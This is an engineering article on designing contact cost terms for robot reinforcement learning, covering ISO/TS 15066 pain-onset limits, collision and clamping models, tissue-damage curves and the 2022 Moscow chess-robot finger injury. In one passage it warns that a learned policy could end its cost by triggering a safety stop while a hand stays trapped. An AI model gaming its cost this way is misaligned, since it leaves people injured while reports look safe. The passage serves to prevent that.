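# Robot contact costs and the injuries that peak force and pressure limits miss

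## What a peak limit measures and how it becomes a cost

A contact cost is a number that a training program computes from physical contact between a robot and a person. It rises when the robot touches someone too hard, and the robot has to learn its task while keeping the cost low or within a set budget. The usual contact cost depends only on the highest force or pressure in each contact, which the designer compares with a table of limits.

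Those tables come from industrial safety. Factories long kept robot arms behind fences, but over the past two decades manufacturers have introduced lighter arms with rounded edges, called collaborative robots or cobots. They share a workbench with people and will sometimes bump into them. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification with four ways to run a robot beside a person. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that only one of them, power and force limiting, accounts for physical contact. It allows the robot to touch a person as long as force and pressure stay below a limit for that part of the body. The limits are meant to mark pain onset, the load at which a person first reports that pressure has become pain.

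### Writing contact into the learning problem

In reinforcement learning a policy, the rule that picks the robot's next action, earns a reward for what it does, and training adjusts the policy so that it earns more. A designer who wants gentle behaviour can subtract a penalty from the reward for every hard touch. This creates an exchange rate between speed and force, and if the task pays well enough the policy will buy speed with force. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two accounts instead:

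maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ is the situation at time step t, aₜ the action, r the reward and c the cost. The sums run over one episode (one attempt at the task), E is the average over many episodes, and d is the cost budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) credits the framework to Altman's 1999 work and writes it with several costs, each with its own threshold. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that, unlike a penalty, the constraint limits the search for high reward to policies whose costs stay within the budgets.

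The mathematics leaves the choice of c open. A common pattern in other fields is a cost that stays at or near zero until some quantity crosses a line. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the cost is high inside the overheated region and low or zero outside it. For contact, let F̂ be the peak force of one contact and F_lim the limit for the body part. The fixed version of the cost is

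c = 0 if F̂ ≤ F_lim, and c = 1 if F̂ > F_lim

and the growing version is

c = max(0, (F̂ − F_lim) / F_lim).

A pressure version has the same form, with peak pressure in place of force. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that grows above 50 N, but includes it in the reward and adds a bonus for contact below 50 N.

Under the fixed penalty, a budget of 0.01 per episode allows one offending contact in a hundred episodes, whether that contact reaches 150 N or 1,500 N. With a limit of 140 N, the growing penalty is 0.07 at 150 N and 9.7 at 1,500 N. This is better, but it treats one contact at 1,500 N as equivalent to about 136 contacts at 150 N. Designers choose a linear penalty because it is simple, and no injury data support that ratio.

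In both versions, the formula applies the budget to an average, but a single unsafe action can injure a person standing next to the robot. According to *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy may satisfy its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions.

The designer also has to decide when to add the cost. A program that adds it once per contact must wait until the contact ends to determine the peak. A program that adds it at every time step above the limit penalizes long violations more than short ones. Contact that stays just below F_lim adds no cost under either scheme, however long it lasts.

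### Where the limits come from

The older source of the limits is a set of recommendations from the German accident insurers. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from their umbrella body, the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), gives the history. The DGUV's research institute, the IFA, searched the literature and databases for injuries from external mechanical loads and drew up first reference values for impact, clamping force and surface pressure, which appeared as the BG/BGIA recommendation of 2009.

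The second source is a DGUV-supported pain study at the University of Mainz. Researchers slowly pressed a small, angular plunger into 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, stopping at each point when the volunteer reported the onset of pain. According to Zanella and colleagues, both sources cover only slow, sustained loading. A collision starts with a short impact, and tissue tolerates more force when the load is brief. ISO/TS 15066 therefore treats contact of less than 0.5 s as transient and allows at least twice the limit for quasi-static contact, in which force persists. DGUV describes these multipliers as estimates, which later experiments had to check.

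The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, ran those experiments between 2015 and 2019. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report roughly 29,000 individual results from 112 volunteers in five groups. For slow loads, the team used an algometer, the same kind of apparatus as in Mainz. An operator turns a hand crank that pushes a rod against the body, and the volunteer uses a switch to make the rod recoil as soon as the pressure becomes slightly painful. For impacts, the team used a pendulum with a mass of about 16 kg in one session and about 6 kg in another. It struck the same point repeatedly, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The threshold lies between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the team took the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow.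 Physicians ruled out any test on the neck muscle because nerve tracts for vital functions run close by, which left 28 points.

Each load came through two probes. The semi-sharp one was an aluminium block with a face of 14 by 14 mm and edges rounded to a radius of 2 mm, and a thin foil on it measured pressure. The blunt one was 30 mm across and made of compliant foam, which spread the force evenly. The two probes reflect the way the insurers combine force and pressure limits:

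F(A) = p_lim · A for small contact areas A, and F(A) = F_lim for larger ones.

For small contact areas, the pressure limit p_lim determines the permitted force, which grows with the area. Above a certain area, the force limit applies instead, and a larger area no longer raises the permitted force. Behrens and Pliske say an assessor must check both limits because nobody knows in advance at what area this change occurs.

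The results show how uneven the evidence behind a single table is. In the comparison below, the ISO/TS 15066 values are those reprinted in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023), and the transient column doubles them. The measured values are the ones Behrens and Pliske propose for blunt contact, given as a range where a region contains several test points.

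| Body region | ISO/TS 15066, quasi-static (N) | Measured, quasi-static (N) | ISO/TS 15066, transient (N) | Measured, transient (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 130–190 | 280 | 250–480 |
| Lower arms | 160 | 90–110 | 320 | 150–190 |
| Upper arms | 150 | 70–100 | 300 | 130–160 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 70–100 | 420 | 110–200 |
| Chest | 140 | 60–90 | 280 | 110–120 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 80 |
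| Thighs and knees | 220 | 160–170 | 440 | 220–310 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 150 | 260 | 270–280 |

The older limits still work well for the hand, but for the trunk and arms they are far above the loads at which the Magdeburg volunteers reported pain. For transient contact with the chest or abdomen, they are more than twice as high. Part of the gap may come from the literature search behind the older values, which collected injuries rather than first reports of pain. The rule that doubles the quasi-static limit for transient contact also contributes, because the measured ratio of transient to quasi-static force was below 2 at 17 of the 28 points. The ratio ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the dominant forefinger. A cost that doubles every limit for short contacts is therefore about right for hands but too lenient for much of the rest of the body.

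Both the insurers and ISO/TS 15066 aim to set their limits at the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three in four of the measured thresholds lie at or below the limit. For a blunt impact on the back of the non-dominant hand, Behrens and Pliske give a median threshold of 188 N, a third quartile of 253 N and a lowest result of 46 N. A contact just under the limit will therefore hurt most people a little. A designer who wants contact to be painless for nearly everyone has to start penalizing it well below the published limit.

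The pressure limits have weaker support than the force limits. The Fraunhofer team repeated the Mainz procedure with a control group of 11 people and found much lower pressures at most points, such as 70 N/cm² instead of 260 for the palm of the non-dominant hand and 40 instead of 140 for the abdominal muscle. The forces in the two studies differed far less, which suggests that the laboratories processed their pressure readings differently. The control group was small compared with the hundred people in the Mainz study, but the Mainz pressures are hard to reconcile with the impact data. At 18 of the 28 points, they imply that a short blow hurts at a lower pressure than a slow squeeze, while the force data show the opposite at every point. Behrens and Pliske also mention a 2019 South Korean study with results similar to theirs, and they recommend their own values for future standards.

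The choice of pressure limit changes a contact cost considerably. If the palm tolerates 160 N over a large area, the force limit is stricter than the Mainz pressure limit above about 0.6 cm², and stricter than the Fraunhofer pressure limit above about 2.3 cm². A 1 cm² contact would therefore have a limit of 160 N using the Mainz pressure and 70 N using the Fraunhofer pressure.

The official limits do not yet reflect this evidence. ISO published the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot cells, in February 2025. That edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, and its Annex M gives limits for quasi-static and transient contact. Zanella and colleagues report that it kept the limits unchanged, but DGUV expects the next revision to take the newer measurements into account. The annex is informative, which means it gives guidance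 and sets no requirement. The standard also excludes medical robots, service robots, consumer products and any place open to the public. Anyone who trains a home or care robot against these limits is therefore using numbers from a setting with only working adults.

### From a force limit to a speed

A force limit is awkward to use in planning because the force is known only after the robot has hit someone. ISO/TS 15066 therefore uses a simple model of the collision to convert the limit into a maximum robot speed before contact. Zanella and colleagues give the full derivation.

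The model has two masses with a spring between them. The first mass is the robot's effective mass, the mass it presents at the contact point in the direction of impact. The second is the effective mass of the body part. The spring has stiffness k and represents the tissue. The person is at rest and the robot arrives at speed v.

The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed v*. Momentum does not change, so

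m_robot · v = (m_robot + m_human) · v*, which gives v* = v · m_robot / (m_robot + m_human).

At that moment the two masses together carry less kinetic energy than the robot brought in. The difference is

½ m_robot v² − ½ (m_robot + m_human) v*² = ½ μ v², with 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_human.

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy is now in the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k, so F²/2k = ½ μ v² and therefore

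F = v √(μk).

This is the peak force of the collision. Setting it equal to the limit gives the permitted speed:

v_max = F_lim / √(μk).

Earlier derivations assumed a fully inelastic collision, in which the tissue absorbs all the lost energy. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary. The load peaks at the moment of greatest compression, so whether the two bodies then bounce apart or stay together does not affect the peak.

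For example, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg might meet a hand at 0.25 m/s. The table that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reprint gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. The reduced mass is 4 × 0.6 / 4.6 = 0.52 kg. The square root of μk is 198 N per m/s, so the peak force is 0.25 × 198, or about 49 N. The tissue compresses by roughly two-thirds of a millimetre. Only 0.016 J of the arm's 0.125 J of kinetic energy goes into the spring, and the rest stays in the shared motion of the arm and hand.

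The hand's limits are 140 N for quasi-static contact and 280 N for transient contact. In the model, the whole contact lasts about 8 milliseconds, so the transient limit applies, and the collision's peak force of 49 N is less than a fifth of it. Both versions of the peak cost are zero. The arm would reach the transient limit at 1.4 m/s and the quasi-static limit at 0.7 m/s. But 49 N is just above the lowest result that Behrens and Pliske recorded on the back of the hand.

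The force on the hand is low here because the hand is light and free to move. Even an arm of unlimited mass at the same speed would produce only 53 N, because the reduced mass can never exceed the hand's 0.6 kg. The force rises if something behind the hand stops it from recoiling, and heavier parts of the body are less protected even when they are free to move. If the same arm hits a shoulder at 0.25 m/s, the specification's values of 40 kg and 35 N/mm give a force of 89 N. This is far below the doubled ISO limit of 420 N, but about four-fifths of the 110 N limit that Behrens and Pliske propose for the shoulder joint.

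ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass by adding the payload to half the mass of the moving parts, so an unloaded arm with 8 kg of moving parts counts as 4 kg. The true effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact, and engineers can compute it from the arm's inertia matrix. Zanella and colleagues point out that the ISO formula can overestimate or underestimate this mass. An overestimate makes the robot work more slowly than it needs to, while an underestimate permits too high a speed, so a collision may exceed the limit.

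A cost computed from simulated forces does not need the mass estimate, but it can understate the peak if the simulator's time step is too long. Suppose the simulator advances in steps of a sixtieth of a second, resolves the whole 8-millisecond collision in one step and reports the average force over that step. For an elastic collision in the example, the simulator would report about 16 N, a third of the true peak. Before comparing a simulated force with any limit, a designer should check that the time step is short compared with the duration of the contact, or compute the peak from the impact speed with the formula above.

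### What speaks for peak limits, and what they omit

Despite these doubts, peak force and peak pressure are clearly defined and can be both measured and simulated, which is true of few other measures of harm. Peak force is the largest contact force between first touch and separation. Peak pressure is the largest pressure at any time and at any point on the contact surface, which is harder to record but just as clearly defined. A test engineer can put an instrument where the person would be, run the robot and read off the peak value, and a learning program can compute the same quantity in simulation.

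The second advantage is that pain usually comes before injury. The physicians on the Fraunhofer studies started with the arms and legs, which withstand external loads well. They allowed tests on more delicate points only after the first results showed that pain occurs at significantly lower forces than severe injury. An examiner checked each tested spot for swelling or bleeding under the skin, and no incident in five years of tests led to an insurance settlement. So a limit near pain onset leaves a margin for the kind of contact tested, which was one load at a time from a smooth probe on a healthy adult. DGUV also describes a more permissive criterion, the onset of swelling or a small bruise, as an alternative where the risk assessment allows it.

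The margin depends on those conditions. In the Fraunhofer data, Behrens and Pliske found statistically that both the type of load (slow or sudden) and the shape of the probe changed the force at which pain began at all 28 points. The official tables account for this with separate limits for short and long contact, for force and pressure, and for each region of the body. A learning program that stores one peak value per contact and compares it with one number loses most of that information. The tables themselves omit depth and history. The contacts in every pair below can all have the same peak force of 49 N.

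| Left out | A mild case at 49 N | A worse case at 49 N |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A knock that ends after 8 milliseconds | A squeeze that lasts ten seconds |
| Contact geometry | A padded cover several centimetres wide | The corner of a metal sheet in the gripper |
| Body region | The palm of the hand | The eye |
| Depth | Load that stays in the skin and the tissue just beneath it | Load that deforms muscle against bone |
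| History | The first touch of the day | The two-hundredth touch on the same spot |

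## Cost terms for clamping and entrapment

In July 2022 a chess-playing robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at a tournament in Moscow. The arm took one of the boy's pieces and then closed on his finger as he reached to make his move (Associated Press, *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event*, 2022). Four adults struggled to free him. It took them about 15 seconds (The Times of Israel, *Chess-playing robot turns violent mid-match, breaks kid’s finger*, 2022). The boy returned the next day to finish the tournament with his finger in a cast (The Moscow Times, *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger*, 2022).

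The boy could not pull his finger away. Safety engineers call this constrained contact, which is unrelated to the constraints in constrained learning. If the force also persists, the contact is called clamping. A body part that cannot recoil takes a harder first impact, and the sustained force then keeps damaging tissue until the robot lets go or someone frees the person. The boy's finger may have broken at the first squeeze or in the seconds after it, so a contact cost needs one term for the impact and another for the sustained force.

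### The first impact on a hand that cannot recoil

In the running example, the 4 kg arm meets a free hand at 0.25 m/s with a peak force of 49 N. Now suppose the hand rests on a table and the arm comes down on it at the same speed. The table holds the hand still, which in the spring model of the previous section amounts to giving it infinite mass. The term 1/m_human disappears, the reduced mass μ rises from 0.52 kg to the robot's full 4 kg, and

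F = v √(m_robot · k) = 0.25 × √(4 × 75,000) ≈ 137 N.

At the same speed, the peak force on a clamped hand is 2.8 times that on a free hand. The tissue absorbs all 0.125 J of the arm's kinetic energy, compared with 0.016 J when the hand is free, and compresses by 1.8 mm instead of two-thirds of a millimetre. Blocking the recoil multiplies the peak force by √(1 + m_robot/m_human). For a back with an effective mass of 40 kg, the factor is only 1.05, because the back hardly recoils anyway. The effect is largest when a heavy arm hits a light body part such as the hand, which is also the part most likely to be in the robot's way.

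Zanella and colleagues write the clamped case as a limit on energy. When the body part cannot move, all of the robot's kinetic energy may end up in the tissue, so the condition is

½ m_robot v² ≤ F_lim² / 2k.

With the hand's quasi-static limit of 140 N, the right-hand side is 0.131 J, so the arm in the example just passes with 0.125 J. Its highest permitted speed is 0.26 m/s, but the same force limit would let it hit a free hand at 0.7 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 has no equivalent of this formula. It applies a lower force limit to quasi-static contact but leaves the masses in the collision model unchanged. Zanella and colleagues conclude that this approach may underestimate the risk of clamping.

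They also calculated how much the stricter rule slows one common arm, the Franka Emika Panda, averaged over many postures and directions. If clamping is possible, the permitted speed falls to 49% of the free-contact speed near the chest and 26% near the hands. Halving the force limit alone would reduce the speed to 50%, so almost the whole reduction near the chest comes from the lower limit. Near the hands, the speed roughly halves again because a clamped hand cannot recoil.

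Even 137 N may be too low an estimate. The formula treats the arm as a freely moving mass, but a real arm has motors that keep driving it forward until the controller detects the collision. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,250 collisions between three robots and a force-measuring device. The device was fixed in place for clamped collisions and sat on a sliding carriage, with a total mass of 5.3 kg, for free ones. The team then calculated the mass that would have produced the measured impulse (force added up over time). At low speeds, one collaborative arm, the UR10e, hit the fixed device as if it had a mass of 60 kg, although its calculated effective mass was 12.5 kg. The team suspects that the arm's dynamics and its controller's behaviour account for the difference.

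The same experiments show how much the contact force depends on whether the struck object can recoil. A KUKA Cybertech, a conventional industrial robot that weighs about 255 kg, exerted less than 280 N on the sliding carriage at every speed tested, up to 0.6 m/s, without any padding. In one of the test positions, it exerted more than 500 N, the top of the measuring range, on the fixed device at speeds above 0.30 m/s, even with a soft cover that signaled the robot to stop on contact.

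### Which limit applies to a short pinch

At 137 N the arm stays just below the quasi-static limit of 140 N and far below the transient limit of 280 N. Which limit applies depends on how one reads ISO/TS 15066. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found conflicting definitions in the specification. An early passage defines contact as quasi-static if the body part cannot move and transient if it can recoil, whatever the duration. A later passage also requires quasi-static contact to last and transient contact to be short. The instruments that engineers use to check compliance compare the early part of the force curve with the transient limit and the later part with the quasi-static limit, whether or not the body part could move.

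When a robot pins a hand against a table and releases it a moment later, the contact fits neither of the later definitions. This case is common because most collaborative robots stop or back away after a collision. Kirschner and colleagues set out five ways an engineer might handle it. The last column below applies each to the 4 kg arm in the running example.

| Reading | Source of the force estimate | Limit for the hand | Permitted speed |
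|---|---|---|---|
| A | Formula, with the hand free to recoil | 280 N | 1.4 m/s |
| B1 | Formula, with an immovable hand and the ISO estimate of robot mass | 280 N | 0.51 m/s |
| B2 | As B1, with the robot mass calculated for its posture | 280 N | 0.51 m/s, if that mass is also 4 kg |
| C | Measurement | 140 N | 0.26 m/s, if measurement agrees with the formula |
| D | Measurement | 280 N | 0.51 m/s, if measurement agrees with the formula |

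The permitted speeds differ more than fivefold. Under reading A the arm may travel at 1.4 m/s, and at that speed the formula for an immovable hand gives about 775 N.

Kirschner and colleagues then tested the formula on four robots. For each robot, they calculated the speed that should produce exactly 280 N on a clamped hand, drove the robot into a measuring device at about that speed, and recorded the peak force. They did this at a central and an outer point of the workspace. The results for reading B1 were as follows.

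| Robot | Speed | Central point | Outer point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5-700 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

All four robots exceeded 280 N at the central point. The team did not run reading A on the hand because it expected forces above 500 N, the most the device could bear. Reading B2 was possible only for the Franka arm, the one robot with a full dynamic model. The posture-dependent mass was 2.9 kg instead of the 5.5 kg from the ISO rule, so the formula allowed a higher speed of 0.55 m/s, and the measured forces rose to 413 and 347 N. The more accurate mass made the prediction worse, apparently because the ISO rule's overestimate of the mass had partly compensated for force that the formula leaves out. For the back, Kirschner and colleagues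 report that the formula overestimated the force in most tests, which would slow robots down for no benefit.

They advise against using the formula for short constrained impacts. A usable model would need to account for how sensitively the robot detects contact and how far it travels while braking, and both change with posture. They propose using measured maps of force against speed and position instead, but measurement is slow. They estimate that finding a safe setting takes about 0.87 hours for one contact point and one body part, and more than five hours for three points and two body parts.

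A learning program can avoid some of this work, because a simulator can run the real controller, with its detection delay and motor torque, against an immovable hand. The designer still has to check a few simulated collisions against measurements on the actual robot. Other researchers differ on which force limit to use. Svarny and colleagues use the infinite-mass formula with 280 N for the first half second and 140 N after that. Zanella and colleagues would apply the quasi-static limit whenever clamping is possible. The second choice is safer for a learned policy, because allowing 280 N relies on the robot letting go almost at once, which the policy has yet to learn during training.

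### What a sustained hold does to tissue

Suppose the arm settles after the impact and presses the hand against the table with 100 N. The peak force is 137 N, from the impact, whether the arm lets go after one second or sixty. A peak-force cost with a limit of 140 N is therefore zero in both cases.

Sustained compression damages tissue in two ways. It squeezes small blood vessels shut, so cells run short of oxygen, and it deforms the cells directly. Much of the research comes from the study of pressure ulcers, wounds that form where bone presses on soft tissue in people who cannot move. Linder-Ganz and Gefen, in *The Effects of Pressure and Shear on Capillary Closure*, describe how pressure and sideways shear may collapse the capillaries in muscle, and mention the growing view that lack of blood alone cannot explain the damage. Sargent, Wark and colleagues (2024) report evidence for that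 view in *An ex vivo animal model*. They removed muscles from rats, which cut off the blood flow, and pressed on them for between 30 minutes and two hours. Cells still died, mostly near the point of contact. Much higher forces cause crush injuries, in which the compression directly tears blood vessels or breaks bone.

Reswick and Rogers's curve, based on more than 980 human cases, is one of the two usual references for how much pressure tissue tolerates for how long. The tolerated pressure falls steadily as time increases. The review *How Much Time Does it Take to Get a Pressure Ulcer?* (2008) puts the curve's limit at about six hours for a pressure close to diastolic blood pressure, and at less than one hour for about four times systolic pressure. For someone with a blood pressure of 120 over 80, those pressures are roughly 1.1 and 6.4 N/cm². A later article, *Reswick and Rogers pressure-time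 curve for pressure ulcer risk. Part 2* (2009), calls the curve inaccurate at both ends of its timescale and unsuitable for injuries that begin deep in the tissue. A pinch by a robot lasts seconds or minutes, so it falls at the short end of that timescale.

Linder-Ganz and colleagues published the second curve in 2006, from experiments on the muscles of albino rats. Linder, Wagner and Peikenkamp (2026), in *Ambient Pressure Changes as an Unrecognized Risk Factor for Pressure Ulcer Development*, apply it to wheelchair cushions. Muscle cells die when the pressure P, in N/cm², reaches

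P = 2.3 / (1 + e^(0.15(t − 90))) + 0.9,

where t is the time in minutes. Below 0.9 N/cm² the muscle survives indefinitely, and at about 3.2 N/cm² the model predicts immediate cell death. The midpoint is at 90 minutes. Sargent and colleagues found almost the same midpoint, 88 to 90 minutes, but at lower pressures and with a steeper fall. They tested only one muscle for each combination of pressure and time and excluded one result that did not fit, so the agreement is encouraging but weak.

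Neither curve can be used to set how long a robot may pinch a hand. The rat curve is for muscle, and a finger is mostly skin, tendon and bone. A pinch of 100 N over 2 cm² also applies 50 N/cm², about sixteen times the pressure at which the model predicts immediate cell death. Yet pain in the palm began only at around 70 N/cm² in the Fraunhofer control group, so a cost term that applied the rat curve directly to hands would count a firm handshake as an injury.

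The formula's timescale is an equally serious problem. The tolerated pressure starts at 3.20 N/cm² and is still 3.17 after an hour, and about four-fifths of the fall occurs between 75 and 105 minutes. Because the curve is flat in the first minutes, it doesn't show how to trade force against seconds and can't justify a particular weight on a ten-second hold.

The experiments do support the more modest claim that longer holding is worse. When Sargent and colleagues loaded rat muscle, longer loading killed more cells at all but one pressure. Higher pressure did not reliably kill more, and at three of the four durations the highest pressure killed fewer cells than the medium one. Damage may also take hours to become visible, so a hand that looks unharmed on release may still be injured.

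The lack of an exact curve matters less for accidental clamping, because no task requires the robot to trap somebody's hand and the designer does not need to find the longest acceptable hold. The weight on duration only has to be large enough that letting go is always the better choice for the policy. A care robot that supports a patient's arm on purpose is harder to design for, because the designer needs a tolerance limit that nobody has measured.

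### Why transferred energy does not measure a hold

A single energy measure might cover both the impact and the hold. Zanella and colleagues list this among the possible advantages of energy-based injury thresholds. They say such thresholds combine the size of a force with its duration, and so capture cumulative load in sustained contact.

In a static hold, a robot stops transferring energy to a hand once the tissue stops compressing, because the energy transferred is force multiplied by the distance the tissue gives way. In the example, pressing with 100 N compresses the tissue by 1.3 mm and stores 0.067 J, whether the hold lasts one second or sixty. Real tissue creeps a little under constant load. If it gave way by another half millimetre over the minute, the robot would transfer another 0.05 J, which is still less than the 0.125 J of the first impact. The motors may draw current throughout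 the hold, but that energy turns into heat in the motors.

Zanella and colleagues describe controllers with a virtual energy tank, which starts with a fixed amount of energy and drains as the controller delivers energy to the arm. They cite work in which a reinforcement learning agent learned to stay within such a limit. The tank is a sensible protection against a hard impact, but once the arm is pressing steadily on a trapped hand, the controller delivers no further mechanical energy, so the agent can keep pressing indefinitely without draining the tank. A limit on power has the same gap, because power is force multiplied by speed and the speed is zero.

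Zanella and colleagues similarly say at the end of their paper that collision-based measures cannot capture the risk of prolonged contact and that new methods are needed. Energy therefore belongs in the impact term, where it leads to the same speed limit as force, but the term for the hold needs a quantity that keeps growing with time.

### A cost that runs until release

The cost can start from a flag b, which equals 1 while the robot presses on or encloses a body part that cannot move away and 0 otherwise. In a simulator the program can set the flag from the forces on the body part. If a table, a wall or the other jaw of the gripper pushes back with, say, at least half of the robot's force, the recoil is blocked. The impact term is the growing peak cost from the previous section with a limit that depends on the flag:

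c_impact = max(0, (F̂ − F_b) / F_b), with F_b = 140 N for a hand if b = 1 and 280 N if b = 0.

The hold term adds a charge at every time step:

c_hold = Σ bₜ (a + Fₜ / 140 N) Δt.

Here Fₜ is the force at time step t, Δt is the length of the step in seconds, and a is a fixed penalty per second for trapping someone, whatever the force. The fixed penalty matters when the force is low or the sensor measures it poorly, because a person who cannot get free is still at risk if the arm moves again. With a = 0.2 per second, holding a hand at 100 N gives a cost of 0.9 after one second and 55 after sixty. The value of a is a design choice and is not based on injury data.

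Two simpler alternatives are the force-time integral, which adds up force over time, and a maximum holding time, where the cost starts only after a deadline. The table compares them for four constrained contacts with the hand, using a deadline of half a second, the point at which ISO/TS 15066 stops treating contact as transient.

| Constrained contact | Peak cost (140 N limit) | Energy stored at peak | Force-time integral | Time past deadline | Hold term, a = 0.2 |
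|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 N impact, arm bounces off after 23 ms | 0 | 0.125 J | 2 N·s | 0 s | 0.02 |
| 100 N for 1 s | 0 | 0.067 J | 100 N·s | 0.5 s | 0.9 |
| 100 N for 60 s | 0 | 0.067 J | 6,000 N·s | 59.5 s | 55 |
| 20 N for 300 s | 0 | 0.003 J | 6,000 N·s | 299.5 s | 103 |

The integral treats a minute at 100 N and five minutes at 20 N as equal, but no experiment on hands supports that equivalence. It also makes the impact look negligible, so the impact needs its own term. The integral's advantage is that it keeps growing for as long as the force lasts, so the policy can reduce it by pressing less or releasing sooner. In *The complex interplay between mechanical forces, tissue response and individual susceptibility*, Gefen recommends the same two measures for preventing pressure injuries.

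A deadline is easier to explain and to test with a stopwatch. But it ignores force, and it allows the policy to hold on for 0.49 seconds without penalty, let go and grip again. If missing the deadline incurs a single fixed penalty, the policy also has no incentive to release after the deadline has passed. To take a deadline into account, the policy needs a timer among its observations that tracks how long the hold has lasted, which the designer has to add. The section on combining the terms covers this.

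The two can work together. *A pressure monitoring approach for pressure ulcer prevention* describes a method that warns patients and carers by adding up damage over time while the pressure is between two limits. Pressure below the lower limit adds nothing to the total, however long it lasts, and pressure above the upper limit sets off the alarm at once. A robot cost can copy the upper limit by setting a separate, very small budget for any hold that exceeds either 140 N or the deadline. A lower limit above zero suits contact that the person wants, such as a supporting hand on the back, but the limit should be zero for accidental trapping.

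### Release after a stop

Most safety systems respond to a collision by stopping the robot. This is usually enough when the person's hand is free, but a stopped robot can still pin a trapped hand. None of the three international stop categories includes moving away from the person. In category 0, the system cuts power immediately and the joints brake as fast as they can. In category 1, it brakes under control and then cuts power. In category 2, it stops and keeps the power on.

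Robots behave differently after impact. In the clamped collisions that Svarny and colleagues recorded, the UR10e generally bounced back from the measuring device. The KUKA LBR iiwa stayed in place and pressed with more than the permitted 140 N, even with a soft pad. The heavy Cybertech kept pushing.

The UR10e also shows how a cost based only on peak force can reward the wrong response. When contact with its soft cover triggered an emergency stop, the peak force was 56% lower on average than without a cover. With the milder stop that the cover's makers recommend, it was only 10% lower. But after the emergency stop the joints locked and the arm could not bounce off, so it clamped the device, though with less than 140 N. Training on peak force alone would therefore favor the emergency stop, while a cost that also penalized sustained clamping would favor braking hard and then backing off.

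In free collisions, soft covers reduced the peak by 40% or more, even when they were not connected to the controller. In clamped collisions, they also prolonged the contact and delayed the point at which the robot's own sensors detected it. A cost based only on the peak includes the reduction but omits the longer contact and later detection.

Many training programs end the episode when a safety stop occurs, which also ends the cost. A policy that has trapped a hand can therefore end the cost by triggering a stop while the hand is still under the arm. To prevent this, the designer can let the simulation run until there is a clear gap between the robot and the person. If that is impractical, the program can add a final cost for the time a rescue would take. With the 15 seconds reported from Moscow and a steady 100 N, the hold term gives a final cost of about 14. With either method, the hold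 time should end only when the person is free, because a drop in force is poor evidence of release. Svarny and colleagues saw the force on the device swing up and down after abrupt stops, so a program that treated the first dip as a release would end the cost too soon.

### False detection and the risks of backing away

During training, the cost can use the simulator's complete data on which surfaces touch the hand. A deployed robot has to detect trapping with only its own sensors. One clue is how much the arm slows. In the running example, the arm slows from 0.25 to 0.22 m/s by the moment of peak force if the hand is free, and to zero if the hand is pinned. This clue is less useful for heavy parts of the body, because the arm slows sharply even when they are free. Against a free back with an effective mass of 40 kg, it slows to about 0.02 m/s, which is hard to tell from a complete stop.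 A force that persists after the arm has stopped is better evidence, but a person leaning on a stationary robot produces the same signal.

If the robot misses a real case of trapping, the person stays trapped, but if it reacts to a false one, it may pull away from someone relying on it for balance or drop what the two were carrying together. Frequent false alarms in the training cost also teach the policy to avoid contact, even when the task requires it. It therefore makes sense for the robot to respond in steps. At the first sign of trapping, it can stop pushing and let its joints yield, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It can move away once the force persists or a camera confirms that the hand is caught.

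Backing away can also injure people. Reversing slowly along the path the arm arrived by is usually the best option, because that path was clear a moment earlier. But if the gripper itself is holding the finger, as in Moscow, reversing would drag the finger along, so the jaws have to open first. If they also hold a heavy or sharp object, opening them drops it. On an arm with several joints, the elbow may swing towards someone else while the hand retreats. People also rush in to help, and in Moscow four adults were reaching around the arm. The release should therefore be part of the learned behaviour and subject to the same contact cost as any other movement, with rescuers present in some of the training episodes.

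## Cost terms for edges, points and held tools

In the running example, the 4 kg arm hits a free hand at 0.25 m/s with a peak force of 49 N. The calculations so far assumed a broad, smooth contact surface. If the arm is carrying a metal sheet or a screwdriver that reaches the hand first, the same 49 N may break the skin, but the peak-force cost is still zero, as it is for the smooth surface.

Pressure is force divided by the area that carries it, so it rises steeply as the area shrinks.

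| Contact surface | Area | Average pressure at 49 N |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pad | 1 cm² | 49 N/cm² |
| Edge of a 1.5 mm sheet, touching along 10 mm | 0.15 cm² | about 330 N/cm² |
| Tip of 1 mm² | 0.01 cm² | 4,900 N/cm² |

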